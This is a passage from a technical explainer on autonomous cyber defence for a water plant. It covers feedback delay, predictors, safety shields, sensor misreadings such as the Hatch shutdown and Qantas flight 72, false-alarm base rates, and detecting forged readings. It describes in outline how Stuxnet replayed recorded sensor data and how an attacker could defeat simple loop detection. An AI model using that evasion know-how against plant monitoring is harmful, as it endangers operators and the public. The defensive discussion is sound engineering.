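| Step | Time (s) | Fresh readings (mm) | One period old (mm) | One period old, smaller corrections (mm) |
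|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 30 | −32 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 60 | 16 | −32 | 48 |
| 3 | 90 | −8 | −128 | 32 |
| 4 | 120 | 4 | −80 | 20 |
| 5 | 150 | −2 | 112 | 12 |
| 6 | 180 | 1 | 232 | 7 |

With old readings, the defender does nothing for the first 30 seconds, because its reading dates from before the disturbance. It then corrects the same 64 millimetres twice, at steps 1 and 2, and the level ends up 128 millimetres too high. The arithmetic assumes that the valve can always deliver the correction. A real valve can only open so far, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but they could continue at that size indefinitely.

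The simplest remedy for delay is to correct less, as the last column shows. When its readings are one period old, the defender can remove at most a quarter of the error per period without causing oscillation. The level then recovers more slowly. After 90 seconds it is still 32 millimetres too low, compared with 8 millimetres too high for the defender with fresh readings. This slower recovery may be acceptable for a tank with metres to spare, but perhaps not for a boiler.

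### Acting again before the first action shows

A defender can't make an all-or-nothing action smaller, but it can still repeat one too soon. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that in real networks, isolating a machine or restoring a service may take seconds, minutes or longer and can overlap with other activity.

Suppose the defender acts every 30 seconds and judges its actions by an alarm count that takes 120 seconds to fall after an attack ends. An attacker is sending harmful commands from one of the waterworks' display hosts. At time zero the defender disconnects that host, which ends the attack. After 30 seconds the count is as high as before, so the defender disconnects the other display host. It disconnects the engineering workstation at 60 seconds and the PLC's network link at 90 seconds. At 120 seconds the count falls and the defender stops.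 One action would have been enough, but the defender has taken four, and the operators can no longer monitor or control the tank.

In general, the number of actions a defender takes before it sees the first one's effect is the delay divided by the interval between actions, rounded up. A faster defender therefore does more harm if its feedback is no faster. If the defender acted every 10 seconds, it could take 12 actions before it had any evidence about the first. The alarms fell 30 seconds after the defender cut the PLC's link, so a defender that learns from experience could also easily, and wrongly, credit that action with ending the attack.

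### A time budget for a single response

A deadline calculation starts with how long the process can continue before it leaves its safe operating range. For example, if the tank's level is 50 millimetres below its upper limit and rising by 0.5 millimetres per second, it will reach the limit in 100 seconds. These figures are invented.

| Stage | Time needed (s) | Total so far (s) | Distance left to the limit (mm) |
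|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the attack | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Deciding what to do | 5 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Getting a person's approval | 60 | 95 | 2.5 |
| Closing the valve | 10 | 105 | −2.5 |

The response takes 105 seconds, so the level passes the limit by 2.5 millimetres before the valve closes, even though every stage went to plan.

The budget must also include the age of the first reading. If the level was 50 millimetres below the limit 20 seconds ago and has risen 10 millimetres since, only 80 seconds are left. The budget should use the worst-case time for each stage rather than the average. A detector that reports every 30 seconds detects an attack after 15 seconds on average, but a response that relies on that average will be late about half the time.

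Designers can also multiply the rate of rise by the total response time to find the distance at which the defender has to start responding. Here that is 0.5 millimetres per second × 105 seconds = 52.5 millimetres. If an attacker could open the inlet far enough to raise the level by 2 millimetres per second, the distance would be 210 millimetres. Starting earlier gives the defender enough time, but more harmless rises will trigger a response.

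Without the approval stage, the response would take 45 seconds and easily meet the deadline, though whether a person should approve an action depends on more than the time available. But 45 seconds is longer than the 31 seconds that a continuous correction with *k* = 0.05 can tolerate. The same defender could therefore close the valve in time to prevent an overflow but then make the level swing while trying to hold it steady. With a 45-second delay, it would need a *k* below 0.035 to hold the level steady, or below about 0.008 to avoid oscillation altogether.

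### Waiting for the effect

The simplest way to prevent repeated action is for the defender to wait 120 seconds after disconnecting the display host before taking any further action based on the alarm count. If the count hasn't fallen by then, the defender can reasonably conclude that the action failed.

Waiting gives a real attacker more time if the first action was the wrong one. In Le and Stadler's emulated plant, an attacker takes one step every 30 seconds, so a two-minute wait would give it time to find, scan, break into and inspect another host. The defender also needs a reliable upper limit for the delay. If the alarm count sometimes takes 150 seconds to fall, a defender that waits 120 seconds will occasionally act twice.

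The defender can shorten the wait by checking a signal that responds sooner. For actions on the inlet valve, it can check the flow meter within about 10 seconds. While it waits, it can still respond immediately to an alarm about a different machine if the alarm is based on events after the disconnection, because that alarm is new evidence.

### Predicting through the delay

Instead of waiting, a defender can calculate what its recent actions should have done by now. The classic method is the Smith predictor, which O. J. M. Smith published in 1957. It runs two copies of a model of the process, one with the delay and one without. If *y* is the latest measurement, *y*ₙ the output of the delayed model and *y*₀ the output of the model without delay, the controller receives

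*y* + (*y*₀ − *y*ₙ)

The part in brackets is the predicted effect of controller actions that haven't yet appeared in the measurements. In the example with readings one period old, the defender would add its last correction to the old reading and respond to the result. The error would then go 64, 64, −32, 16, −8, 4, −2, the same sequence as with fresh readings, but 30 seconds later.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, proves the general version for linear controllers. If the model and the delay it assumes are exactly right, the delay drops out of the part of the equations that determines stability. The process still responds just as late, so prediction can stop the swings but can't help a response meet its deadline.

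A predictor can't account for a disturbance that is missing from its model, and an attack is usually such a disturbance. Suppose a burst pipe lowers the level in a tank by 1 millimetre per second and the readings are 30 seconds old. The predictor adds the effect of the defender's own actions over those 30 seconds but not the effect of the leak, so it overestimates the level by 30 millimetres for as long as the leak continues.

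The predictor also assumes that the defender's actions work. If the inlet valve is stuck and the level stays 64 millimetres too low, the defender in the example orders a rise of 96 millimetres. Assuming this has worked, it then orders a fall of 48 millimetres to correct the overshoot it expects. Its next three orders are a rise of 168 millimetres, a fall of 156 and a rise of 330. These orders have no effect while the valve is stuck, but if it comes free, it will carry out whichever one is current.

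*Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL. A tutorial and manual* (2023) stresses that the predictor also needs an accurate estimate of the delay to be stable in practice. Wafi gives a condition that guarantees stability if only the assumed delay is wrong. For a loop that would remove 5 per cent of the error per second without a delay, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1/*k*, or 20 seconds. The condition applies only to processes that settle by themselves. A tank doesn't, because its level stays wherever the last disturbance left it. According to *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022), the Smith predictor can still stabilise a process of this kind, but not one that runs away from its set point.

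The Smith predictor assumes a constant delay, but network delays vary with traffic. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* warns that the predictor may perform worse when the delay changes significantly, and instead uses an estimate based on the longest expected delay. The problem is worse for a defender than for an ordinary controller, because an attack may flood the network and lengthen the delay.

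Wafi also reports simulations of a learned controller for a sticky valve, carried over from a 2024 conference paper. The process was slow, with a time constant of about 156 seconds (the time it takes to complete roughly 63 per cent of its response to a change). The controller learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator with no delay. Wafi then froze its policy and tested it with delays from 5 to 300 seconds. Without a predictor, it worked at delays below about 20 seconds and did worse at longer ones. Two kinds of conventional controller also deteriorated, and their responses diverged at 300 seconds, so the problem wasn't limited to the learned controller. The 20-second figure applies to that valve and those settings, but it shows that a controller can do well in a simulator with no delay and still perform poorly when feedback is delayed.

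With a Smith predictor, the controllers tracked their targets similarly well across the delays shown, even on a version of the process that runs away without control. This seems to contradict *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*. Wafi cautions that a run of limited length doesn't guarantee stability, and that a system can be unstable internally while its output looks fine. It would be rash to rely on a Smith predictor for a runaway process on the basis of these plots.

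### Adding recent actions to a policy's input

A learned policy can account for pending actions without a separate predictor if its input includes them. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the policy receives the current state. In the example with the display hosts, an observation that contains only the alarm count breaks this assumption. A count of 40 with no action pending is a different state from a count of 40 when the defender disconnected a host 30 seconds ago.

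The remedy is to include the actions of the last few periods in the policy's input. The policy can then learn that a high count straight after a disconnection needs no further response. This makes the input larger. Le and Stadler's defender has seven possible actions, so for each set of readings, four pending actions can occur in 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations, and 12 pending actions in nearly 14 billion. A neural network doesn't have to try every combination, but it generally needs more training data as the input grows.

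In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) recommends adding past actions to the policy's input when the delay is short and fixed. For long but regular delays he recommends prediction, and for irregular ones a policy with built-in memory, trained on many different delays. None of these methods guarantees safety, so for dangerous processes he recommends adding explicit safety constraints or a filter that corrects the policy's actions. His ratings of the methods are qualitative and aren't based on experiments comparing them.

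When the delay varies, the policy lacks information about which of its recent actions have already taken effect. A common solution is to hold every action back until the longest possible delay has passed, so that the delay is always the same. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, object that this gives every action the longest delay, even if most messages arrive almost at once. They instead have the policy send a table of actions, with one row for each possible delay. A small program next to the machine measures the actual delay when the message arrives and uses the matching row.

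They tested this method, called ACDA, on simulated walking and running robots. The delays came from three mathematical models of networks and from 100,000 measurements of each of two real WiFi connections, in a university library and an office. The scores are total rewards, so they are comparable only within one task. For a simulated humanoid with the library's delays, the best scores were:

| Method | Handling of delay | Score |
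|---|---|---|
| SAC | None, uses the old observation as it is | 955 |
| BPQL | Holds every action to the worst-case delay | 939 |
| VDPO | Holds every action to the worst-case delay | 1,008 |
| ACDA | Chooses the action for the actual delay | 5,606 |

ACDA's advantage was sometimes smaller. When the delays followed a simple queue model, BPQL scored 5,435 on the humanoid against ACDA's 5,806, and BPQL beat ACDA on a four-legged robot. The constant-delay methods also sometimes did better when they assumed a delay shorter than the worst case, even though that assumption was occasionally wrong. With all these assumptions included, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 tests. The table has no score for a robot without delays, so we can't tell from it how much the delay reduced performance.

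Wikman and colleagues also had to add 5 per cent noise to the robots' actions. The simulator was otherwise completely predictable, and in theory delay does no harm in such a process, because a policy can calculate the present state exactly from an old observation and the actions it has taken since. Delay matters to the extent that something unpredictable can happen in the meantime. The simulated robots faced only noise, but a defender faces an opponent, so these scores may well understate how hard the defender's task is.

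### Shields for delayed observations

A shield is a check that blocks any action predicted to take the process out of its safe range. An ordinary shield treats its latest reading as current. The tank's safe range starts at 1 metre, and a 40-second restart lowers the level by up to 10 centimetres, so a shield with a current reading can allow a restart at 1.10 metres or above. If the reading may be 60 seconds old, the level could have fallen by another 15 centimetres since then, so the shield has to require a reading of at least 1.25 metres.

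*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to long sequences of actions. It models control as a game in which the environment tries to reach an unsafe state and the controlled system tries to avoid it. A computer works out in advance which actions keep the system safe whatever the environment does, and a shield blocks the rest. With a delay of two steps, the shield has only the state from two steps ago and the two actions taken since, so it allows a new action only if that action is safe in every state the environment could have reached by now.

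Solving this game directly quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible action histories grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve it for one step of delay, discard the states from which the system can no longer guarantee safety, and continue with two steps. They can discard those states because a longer delay never makes an unsafe state safe.

When the shield rejects an action, it has to substitute another. It can prefer states that are many steps away from danger, or states that would remain controllable under a long delay. These preferences can differ. At 1.05 metres the tank is close to its lower limit, but the age of the defender's reading hardly matters if the inlet is working and the defender leaves the PLC alone. In practice the two preferences gave similar results, and distance from danger took less computation.

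The team measured the effect of delay in a small grid world, where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it at random. Each result is the average of 100 games of 2,000 steps, using the shield designed to keep the robot farther from danger.

| Delay (steps) | Treasure collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

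With three steps of delay, the robot collected 37 per cent less treasure, because it had to stay further away from a child whose current position was uncertain. Similarly, a defender with delayed feedback would have to leave some attacks alone because it couldn't rule out that responding would be dangerous.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested their shields in a driving simulator with time steps of half a second. The shields prevented every collision in the tested scenarios by braking earlier as the delay grew. Computing the shield for a pedestrian crossing took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. These times are acceptable because the shield is computed in advance, but the models were small, with only a few positions and speeds. A plant with dozens of tanks and pumps would need a much coarser model or a separate shield for each part.

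The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the assumed maximum delay. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no action it could certify as safe, although no accident followed. At the waterworks, a failure would be harder to notice if a supervisory server put new timestamps on old level readings. The shield would treat a two-minute-old reading of 1.25 metres as current and allow a restart, although the level might already be below 1 metre.

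## Finding the readings a defender can misinterpret

Even without an attack, a shield can fail because a server puts new timestamps on old readings, a sensor breaks, data is missing, or an unusual event occurs. In a plant that attackers seldom reach, causes like these probably account for most of the odd readings a defender receives. Forged readings need different tests because an attacker can adapt to the tests.

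Designers can look for these misreadings by going through the signal inventory. For each pattern that would trigger a response, they need to find out what else could produce it and which other measurement would tell the explanations apart. For the waterworks, the result might look like this:

| Misreading | Innocent cause | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data taken for a value | PLC restart, lost link, database reset | The level jumps to exactly 0 | Could the tank have drained that fast? |
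| Old data taken for current | Server repeats the last value | The level stops varying, even by a millimetre | Has the PLC's sequence number gone up? |
| Faulty sensor taken for a real change | Drift, damaged wiring, mislabelled data | One sensor disagrees with the others | Does an independent sensor agree? |
| Rare event taken for an attack | Firefighting, an emergency stop, maintenance | The readings are unusual but consistent | Is there a physical reason or a work order? |

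Nearly every test needs a second source of information, so a defender that receives only one kind of signal can't run most of them.

### Missing data and the Hatch shutdown

When a measurement fails to arrive, the receiving program still has to record something, such as zero, the last known value, or a marker that means "no data". For a water level, zero is the worst of these because it is also a possible and alarming level.

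Suppose two readings taken 5 seconds apart show the tank's level falling from 3 metres to 0. The tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, so water would have to leave at 12,000 litres a second, while the town draws only 50. Even a burst main that took 500 litres a second would lower the level by only 12.5 centimetres in that time. The defender can therefore reject the zero, as long as its designers set the limit on how fast the level can change from what is physically possible, rather than from the fastest change in last month's records.

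After rejecting the zero, the defender has no level reading, which is different from having a normal one. If it fills the gap with the last value, it misreads an old level as the current one. A "no data" marker can trigger a separate rule for this case, such as checking the flow meter and postponing any action that depends on the level.

The 2008 shutdown of a reactor at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia may be a full-scale example of this mistake, but the two main accounts disagree on the crucial point. The protection system that shut the reactor down was conventional automation, not AI, and had no role in defending against attacks.

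The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) reproduces the notice the plant sent on the afternoon of 7 March. Unit 2 was running at full power that day when it lost its condensate feedwater, which replaces the water a reactor boils off. The water level in the reactor fell, and at 14:46 the protection system shut the reactor down. The level was then 3 inches above instrument zero, a reference mark well above the fuel.

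The level kept falling, and at 35 inches below the mark, two emergency cooling systems started and refilled the reactor. At its lowest, the water was about 60 inches below the mark and roughly 90 inches above the fuel. The flow from one of these systems oscillated until operators switched it to manual control. The notice gives no cause for the oscillation and describes the cause of the feedwater loss as under investigation.

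Three months later, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), a story for the Washington Post's website, traced the event to a software update. An engineer had installed it on a computer in the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems. The update was supposed to synchronise the data on both systems, but when the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system. Citing a report to the NRC, Krebs wrote that the safety systems misinterpreted the lack of data as a drop in cooling water. The shutdown lasted 48 hours.

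A spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that the engineer hadn't known a reboot on the business side would force a reset on the control side. The company knew that some computers on the two networks could communicate in both directions but hadn't yet corrected this. Engineers later physically removed the network connections between the affected servers. The spokeswoman said the emergency systems worked as designed and the plant was never in danger.

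According to the plant's own notice, the water level fell by more than 5 feet and the emergency systems had to restore it. That would not have happened if the safety systems had only misread missing data. The two accounts would be consistent if the reset caused another controller to cut off the feedwater. The level would then really have fallen, and shutting the reactor down would have been the correct response. Neither account confirms this. The plant filed its notice less than three hours after the shutdown, before anyone had established the cause, and only Krebs describes the update.

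The remedy depends on which system misread the gap. A second level instrument would have exposed the error if the protection system misread the gap as low water. But if another controller misread it and stopped the feedwater, the second instrument would have confirmed that the reactor was losing water. In that case, the missing test would belong in that controller. A waterworks therefore needs to check every program that uses a signal, including those that only pass data to the defender.

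### Old values that pass as current

On the evening of the Hatch shutdown, the NRC received a report of a smaller problem at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. At 19:14, an operator noticed that the emergency-response data displays for Unit 4 had stopped updating in both the control room and the computer room. Rebooting the displays and computers didn't fix them. The reactor stayed at full power, and nobody appears to have acted on the frozen values.

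In this case a person noticed that the readings had stopped changing. A program compares each reading with its alarm limits, so a reading that froze at a normal value will pass that check indefinitely.

The tank's defender could also check whether the reading has stopped changing, but this check is slow. Suppose that waves and sensor noise make the level vary by a few millimetres, so that a live reading equals the previous one only 30 per cent of the time. During a 40-second restart, the server sends the same value about eight times, which is seven repeats. The probability of seven consecutive repeats from a working sensor is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600. With a reading every 5 seconds, such a run would begin by chance about three times a day. If the defender waits for twelve repeats, it gives a false warning only about once in five months, but the check then takes a minute, longer than the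 restart itself. Even this longer check could give a false warning on a calm night, when the town draws little water and the level may stay within the same millimetre for several minutes.

Comparing the level reading with another signal can be quicker. If the flow meter shows that the inlet is shut and the town is drawing 50 litres a second, the level must fall by 2.5 millimetres a second. After 20 seconds, a reading that hasn't changed is 5 centimetres too high, which is far more than the noise. The comparison doesn't use timestamps, so it also works when the server has renewed them.

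The best remedy, as with resent alarms, is a sequence number sent with each measurement. The PLC has to generate this number, because a number added by the server would go up with every copy, just as the timestamp did.

### False readings on Qantas flight 72

A faulty sensor can be harder to detect than missing data, because it may send fresh, changing values in the normal format. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose down without any command from its pilots. Its flight control computers followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and they weren't defending against an attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years.

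The computers were responding to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls. Lowering the nose reduces the angle. Three separate units supplied this measurement along with airspeed, altitude and other data. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of these units began to send intermittent false values, or spikes. It had probably put the wrong labels on some values, so a different measurement could be labelled as an angle of attack.

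The computers checked for false values by comparing the angles from all three units. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single brief spike to end. On this flight, unit 1 sent spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a new spike could arrive just as the remembered value expired. The computers then commanded the aircraft to pitch down.

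The ATSB reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders and interviews with the crew. The false data began at 12:40:26 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. Fault messages and brief stall and overspeed warnings followed within seconds. The airspeed and altitude fluctuated on the captain's display but were steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments. Nothing else indicated that the aircraft was near a stall or overspeed, so the captain flew by the steady instruments.

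At 12:42:27, two minutes after the first false values, the aircraft abruptly pitched down to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the flight control system didn't respond for about 2 seconds. The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before returning to its previous altitude. At 12:45:08, while the crew were working through the fault messages, it pitched down again, to about 3.5 degrees, and descended 400 feet.

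The first command lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Of those, 12 were seriously injured and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed at 13:32.

Airbus first issued procedures for crews who encountered the same fault, then redesigned the way the flight control computers process the angle of attack. The faulty unit's manufacturer modified the unit's design to make such failures easier to detect. Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, interference and several other causes unlikely, and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

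The unit flagged its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but sent its false air data as valid. A validity flag therefore shows only that the sender's own checks found no problem. A fault in one part of a device is also a reason to doubt its other parts. If the tank's PLC reports a fault in its pressure input, the defender should also doubt its level reading.

The check also treated a fault that lasted for minutes as a series of brief glitches. The false data continued for the rest of the flight, and the ATSB found that a unit with this fault would keep malfunctioning until somebody shut it down. A defender can count how often it rejects each sensor's readings. After, say, three rejections in a minute, it could stop using that sensor until an engineer has checked it, instead of using its readings again after each pause.

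The method of combining sensors also matters. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and one of three sensors reads 50. Averaging that sensor with a healthy one gives 26 degrees, but the median of all three is still 2, however often the spike recurs. The median fails if two sensors go wrong together, for example because both have iced up. Three level sensors wired to the same PLC have a similar weakness, because restarting the PLC interrupts all their readings.

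The ATSB described the original check as very effective. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which its limitation affected an aircraft's path, a rate within what the certification rules allowed. But peer reviews, a safety assessment, testing and simulation had all failed to reveal the limitation. An autonomous defender at one waterworks would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate as many hours, so a clean record there would be weak evidence that it had no faults this rare.

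### Emergency braking and other rare events

A defender can draw the wrong conclusion even when every reading is correct. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues describe a "rare signals problem" from their work on defenders for a simulated convoy of military vehicles. An emergency brake signal is always an anomaly, because drivers hardly ever send one, but it isn't always malicious. A defender that blocks anything unusual could stop the brakes from working when they are most needed.

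More evidence would help the defender tell a real emergency from a false one. This might be an obstacle on the distance sensor, pressure on the brake pedal, or hard braking by the vehicle in front. But there may not be time to collect it. At 80 kilometres an hour a truck travels 22 metres every second, so even a one-second check could cause a collision. The sensible default is usually to let the brake command through and investigate afterwards, although a false command could cause a crash in a closely spaced convoy.

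The person present may not be able to help. Cheah and colleagues point out that the first line of defence in a vehicle is usually a driver who has no security training and may already be overloaded. They also warn that a defence that filters out engine control messages could itself create a danger.

Rare events are hard to learn from data because there are few examples. CISA notes that industrial datasets have trouble capturing safety-related edge cases, and recommends using plant operators' knowledge to fill the gap. At the waterworks, operators could describe what happens to the tank when the fire brigade opens several hydrants, when a large customer refills its own reservoir, or when somebody presses the emergency stop on a pump. The designers could then check what the defender would do in each case, including any that the historian has no record of.

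The set of unusual events also changes. CISA warns that a model can become less accurate when a plant alters its production process. If the waterworks adds a second pump, ordinary starts of that pump will be unlike anything in the defender's training data until someone updates that data.

Tests for implausible readings can also cause errors. In the convoy that Cheah and colleagues simulated, the navigation module had a noise filter that rejected any position too far from its current estimate. The filter is useful against random errors, but once false positions have pulled the estimate far enough from the truth, it rejects correct positions. Recovery then requires blocking the source of the bad data and resetting the navigation module so that it accepts good data again.

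Their scenario involved an attacker, but a restart of the tank's PLC could cause the same problem. Suppose the defender rejects any level that differs from the last accepted one by more than 5 centimetres, and the level falls 10 centimetres during a 40-second restart. The defender rejects the first new reading, although it is correct, and keeps rejecting correct readings until the tank refills.

A better filter lets the permitted change grow with the time since the last accepted reading. At 2.5 millimetres a second, it would allow a change of 10 centimetres after 40 seconds, plus a margin for noise. Accepting any value once a fixed time has passed is simpler but risky, as the filter on flight 72 shows. If a reading is still outside the permitted range, agreement from an independent sensor is a better reason to accept it than elapsed time.

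### How often an alarm would be right

All these non-attack causes contribute to a detector's false-alarm rate, the share of attack-free intervals in which it raises an alarm. Even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones if attacks are rare enough.

Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 intervals. The detector raises an alarm in 95 per cent of the intervals with an attack and in 0.1 per cent of those without one. These figures are invented, and many engineers would be pleased with such a detector. In 10 million intervals there are 100 with an attack, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms in the other intervals. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

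95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.9 per cent. With intervals of 30 seconds there are 2,880 a day, so the detector raises about three false alarms a day.

Better detection would barely help. If the detector caught every attack, an alarm would still be right only about 1 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate makes the difference:

| False alarms per attack-free interval | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
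|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 hours | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 3.5 days | 9% |
| 0.001% | 35 days | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 347 days | 90% |

If the defender restarts the PLC at every alarm, it makes about 1,050 needless restarts a year. Each restart takes 40 seconds, so the tank spends nearly 12 hours a year without a working controller. Most of these restarts do no lasting harm, but one that begins when the tank level is below 1.10 metres takes it below the safe limit of 1 metre. If the level is that low 1 per cent of the time, this would happen about ten times a year.

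The number of needless restarts per attack depends on how long attacks last. If each attack lasts ten minutes, or 20 intervals, and 1 interval in 100,000 falls during an attack, then there is one attack every 2 million intervals, or about every 23 months. The defender would needlessly restart the PLC about 2,000 times for each attack.

Even that could be worthwhile if attacks were damaging enough. With the rewards in the earlier example, where a restart loses 2 points and an ignored attack loses 200, restarting is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1 per cent. One alarm raises the probability to 0.94 per cent, just below that threshold, so the defender should do nothing. If the designers had assumed attacks in 1 of 50,000 intervals instead of 1 in 100,000, one alarm would raise it to 1.9 per cent, and the defender would restart the PLC after every alarm. The rule isn't a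 safe basis for action because it depends so heavily on an assumed prior.

The averages also don't show clusters, such as several false alarms and restarts within a few minutes during a nightly backup. The calculation leaves out any alarms caused by the restarts themselves. If restarts do cause alarms, there will be more than three a day.

Waiting for a second detector to confirm an alarm can make it much more likely that the attack is real. An alarm is 950 times likelier with an attack than without one (95 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 950. If a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent, its alarm multiplies the odds by 950 again. Together, the two alarms raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 90 per cent. Both detectors would give a false alarm at the same time only about once a year. Requiring both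 alarms would miss slightly more attacks, because both detectors would detect an attack in 90 per cent of the intervals that contain one, compared with 95 per cent for a single detector.

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the detectors being independent. Suppose both watch the same network switch, and half of the first one's false alarms come from events that also set off the second. The second alarm is then only 1.9 times as likely during an attack as without one, and the probability of an attack rises from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent. A second network detector may therefore be worth less than a cheap flow meter with its own link, which is unlikely to fail at the same moment.

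Sending each alarm to a person avoids the needless restarts, but staff would have to dismiss about 105 false alarms for each real one. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators, lead to further human error, and cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. In its worked example of a generator maintenance system, it requires false alarms to be rare and every alarm to come with context. For the tank, useful context would include the age of each reading, whether it is consistent with the flow meter, and whether a backup is running.

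### Language models and contradictory readings

A language model can use written context, so it could in principle recognise any of the misreadings above from a description. The accidents at Hatch and on flight 72 involved fixed rules, so they provide no evidence of how reliably a language model would do this, and CISA gives no error rate with its warning about false answers. Anyone who wants to use a language model as a defender will have to measure how often it acts on stale or contradictory readings.

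Ordinary software outside the model can easily prevent some of these errors. If the log has a gap during a restart, a model summarising it might invent a level for the missing period. The software can compare every number in the summary with the original readings and reject any that no sensor sent. It can also calculate the age of each value so the model doesn't have to subtract timestamps. It can then remove values that are too old to use.

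The model's response time adds to the age of the reading. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial plants, and that cloud connections can add delay. If the model takes 20 seconds to reply while the inlet is shut, the level falls by another 5 centimetres. The software therefore needs to take a new reading before it acts on the reply.

Contradictory readings are a harder test. Suppose the model receives readings showing that the level has stayed at exactly 3.00 metres for 40 seconds, the inlet flow is zero and the town is drawing 50 litres a second. These can't all be true. The most likely explanation is a stale level reading, and the right response is to check whether the PLC is restarting. A model that instead attributes the constant level to an attacker freezing the display, and restarts the PLC, makes the same mistake as the defender in the opening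 example.

Designers can measure this with pairs of cases that differ in one detail. For example, the level reading could be 2 seconds old in one case and 60 seconds old in the other. If the model restarts the PLC equally often in both, it isn't using the reading's age. Another pair could keep the readings the same but add a work order for the sensor to one case. Each case needs many runs because the model's responses vary randomly. Even 100 runs without a needless restart are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. With three false alarms a day, a 3 per cent rate would mean about 30 needless restarts a year.

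For the contradictions that remain, CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, or against their own senses. At the waterworks, that might mean sending someone to look into the tank. This takes minutes, which is too slow to prevent an imminent overflow, but the person can check the water level without relying on the PLC, the server or the model.

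## Detecting feedback that an attacker has falsified

Unlike faulty sensors, attackers can adapt to the defender's tests. They may falsify feedback to hide an attack, so that the defender does nothing while the tank overflows, or to provoke a harmful response, such as restarting a healthy PLC until the tank runs dry. Hiding an attack is usually harder because every signal that would reveal it has to look normal, while a single convincing alarm may be enough to provoke a restart.

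### Stuxnet and replayed readings

The best-known case of falsified feedback hiding an attack is Stuxnet, malware that attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner's analysis of the code, describes a version that infected the controllers protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. It placed itself between the original control program and its sensors, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. The operators' screens and the alarm software received the recording, and an autonomous defender that relied on the same controllers would have received it too.

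A defender can detect a short loop of recorded readings because it repeats the sensor's noise exactly. Suppose a level sensor reports once a second, and two unrelated readings match 30 per cent of the time. The chance that 21 consecutive readings all match the 21 before them is 0.3²¹, or about 1 in 100 billion, so a defender could detect a 21-second loop within a minute. But an attacker who records a whole day, or adds fresh noise to the recording, would pass this test.

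Sequence numbers and digital signatures help if the attacker can only tamper with messages on the network. They don't help against malware inside the PLC, which can give false readings valid numbers and signatures. In that case the defender has to check whether the readings are physically possible.

### Checking the water balance

Water that enters a tank has to leave it or stay there. Over any period,

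change in volume = (inflow − outflow) × time

Suppose a small tank at the waterworks has a floor area of 2 square metres, a measured inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour and a measured outflow of 1.8. At those rates, the stored volume must rise by 0.7 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 35 centimetres an hour. If the level reading stays flat, at least one of the three measurements is wrong.

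The defender has to allow for measurement error before it calls a difference suspicious. If each flow meter is accurate to 1 per cent, their combined error is at most 0.025 + 0.018 = 0.043 cubic metres an hour. If the level sensor is accurate to 5 millimetres, each reading can be wrong by 0.01 cubic metres, and the difference between two readings by 0.02. After *t* hours, the defender should therefore tolerate a mismatch of

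0.043*t* + 0.02 cubic metres

A flat reading produces a mismatch of 0.7*t*, which exceeds the tolerance after about 0.03 hours, or 110 seconds. By then the real level has risen by only about a centimetre.

The check shows that the measurements disagree, but not which one is false or why. A leak or a faulty meter can also break the balance. The check fails if the attacker controls enough of the measurements to make them agree. In each row below, the tank really gains 0.7 cubic metres in an hour.

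| What the attacker forges | Reported inflow | Reported outflow | Reported change in volume | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 1.8 | +0.7 | 0 |
| Level | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
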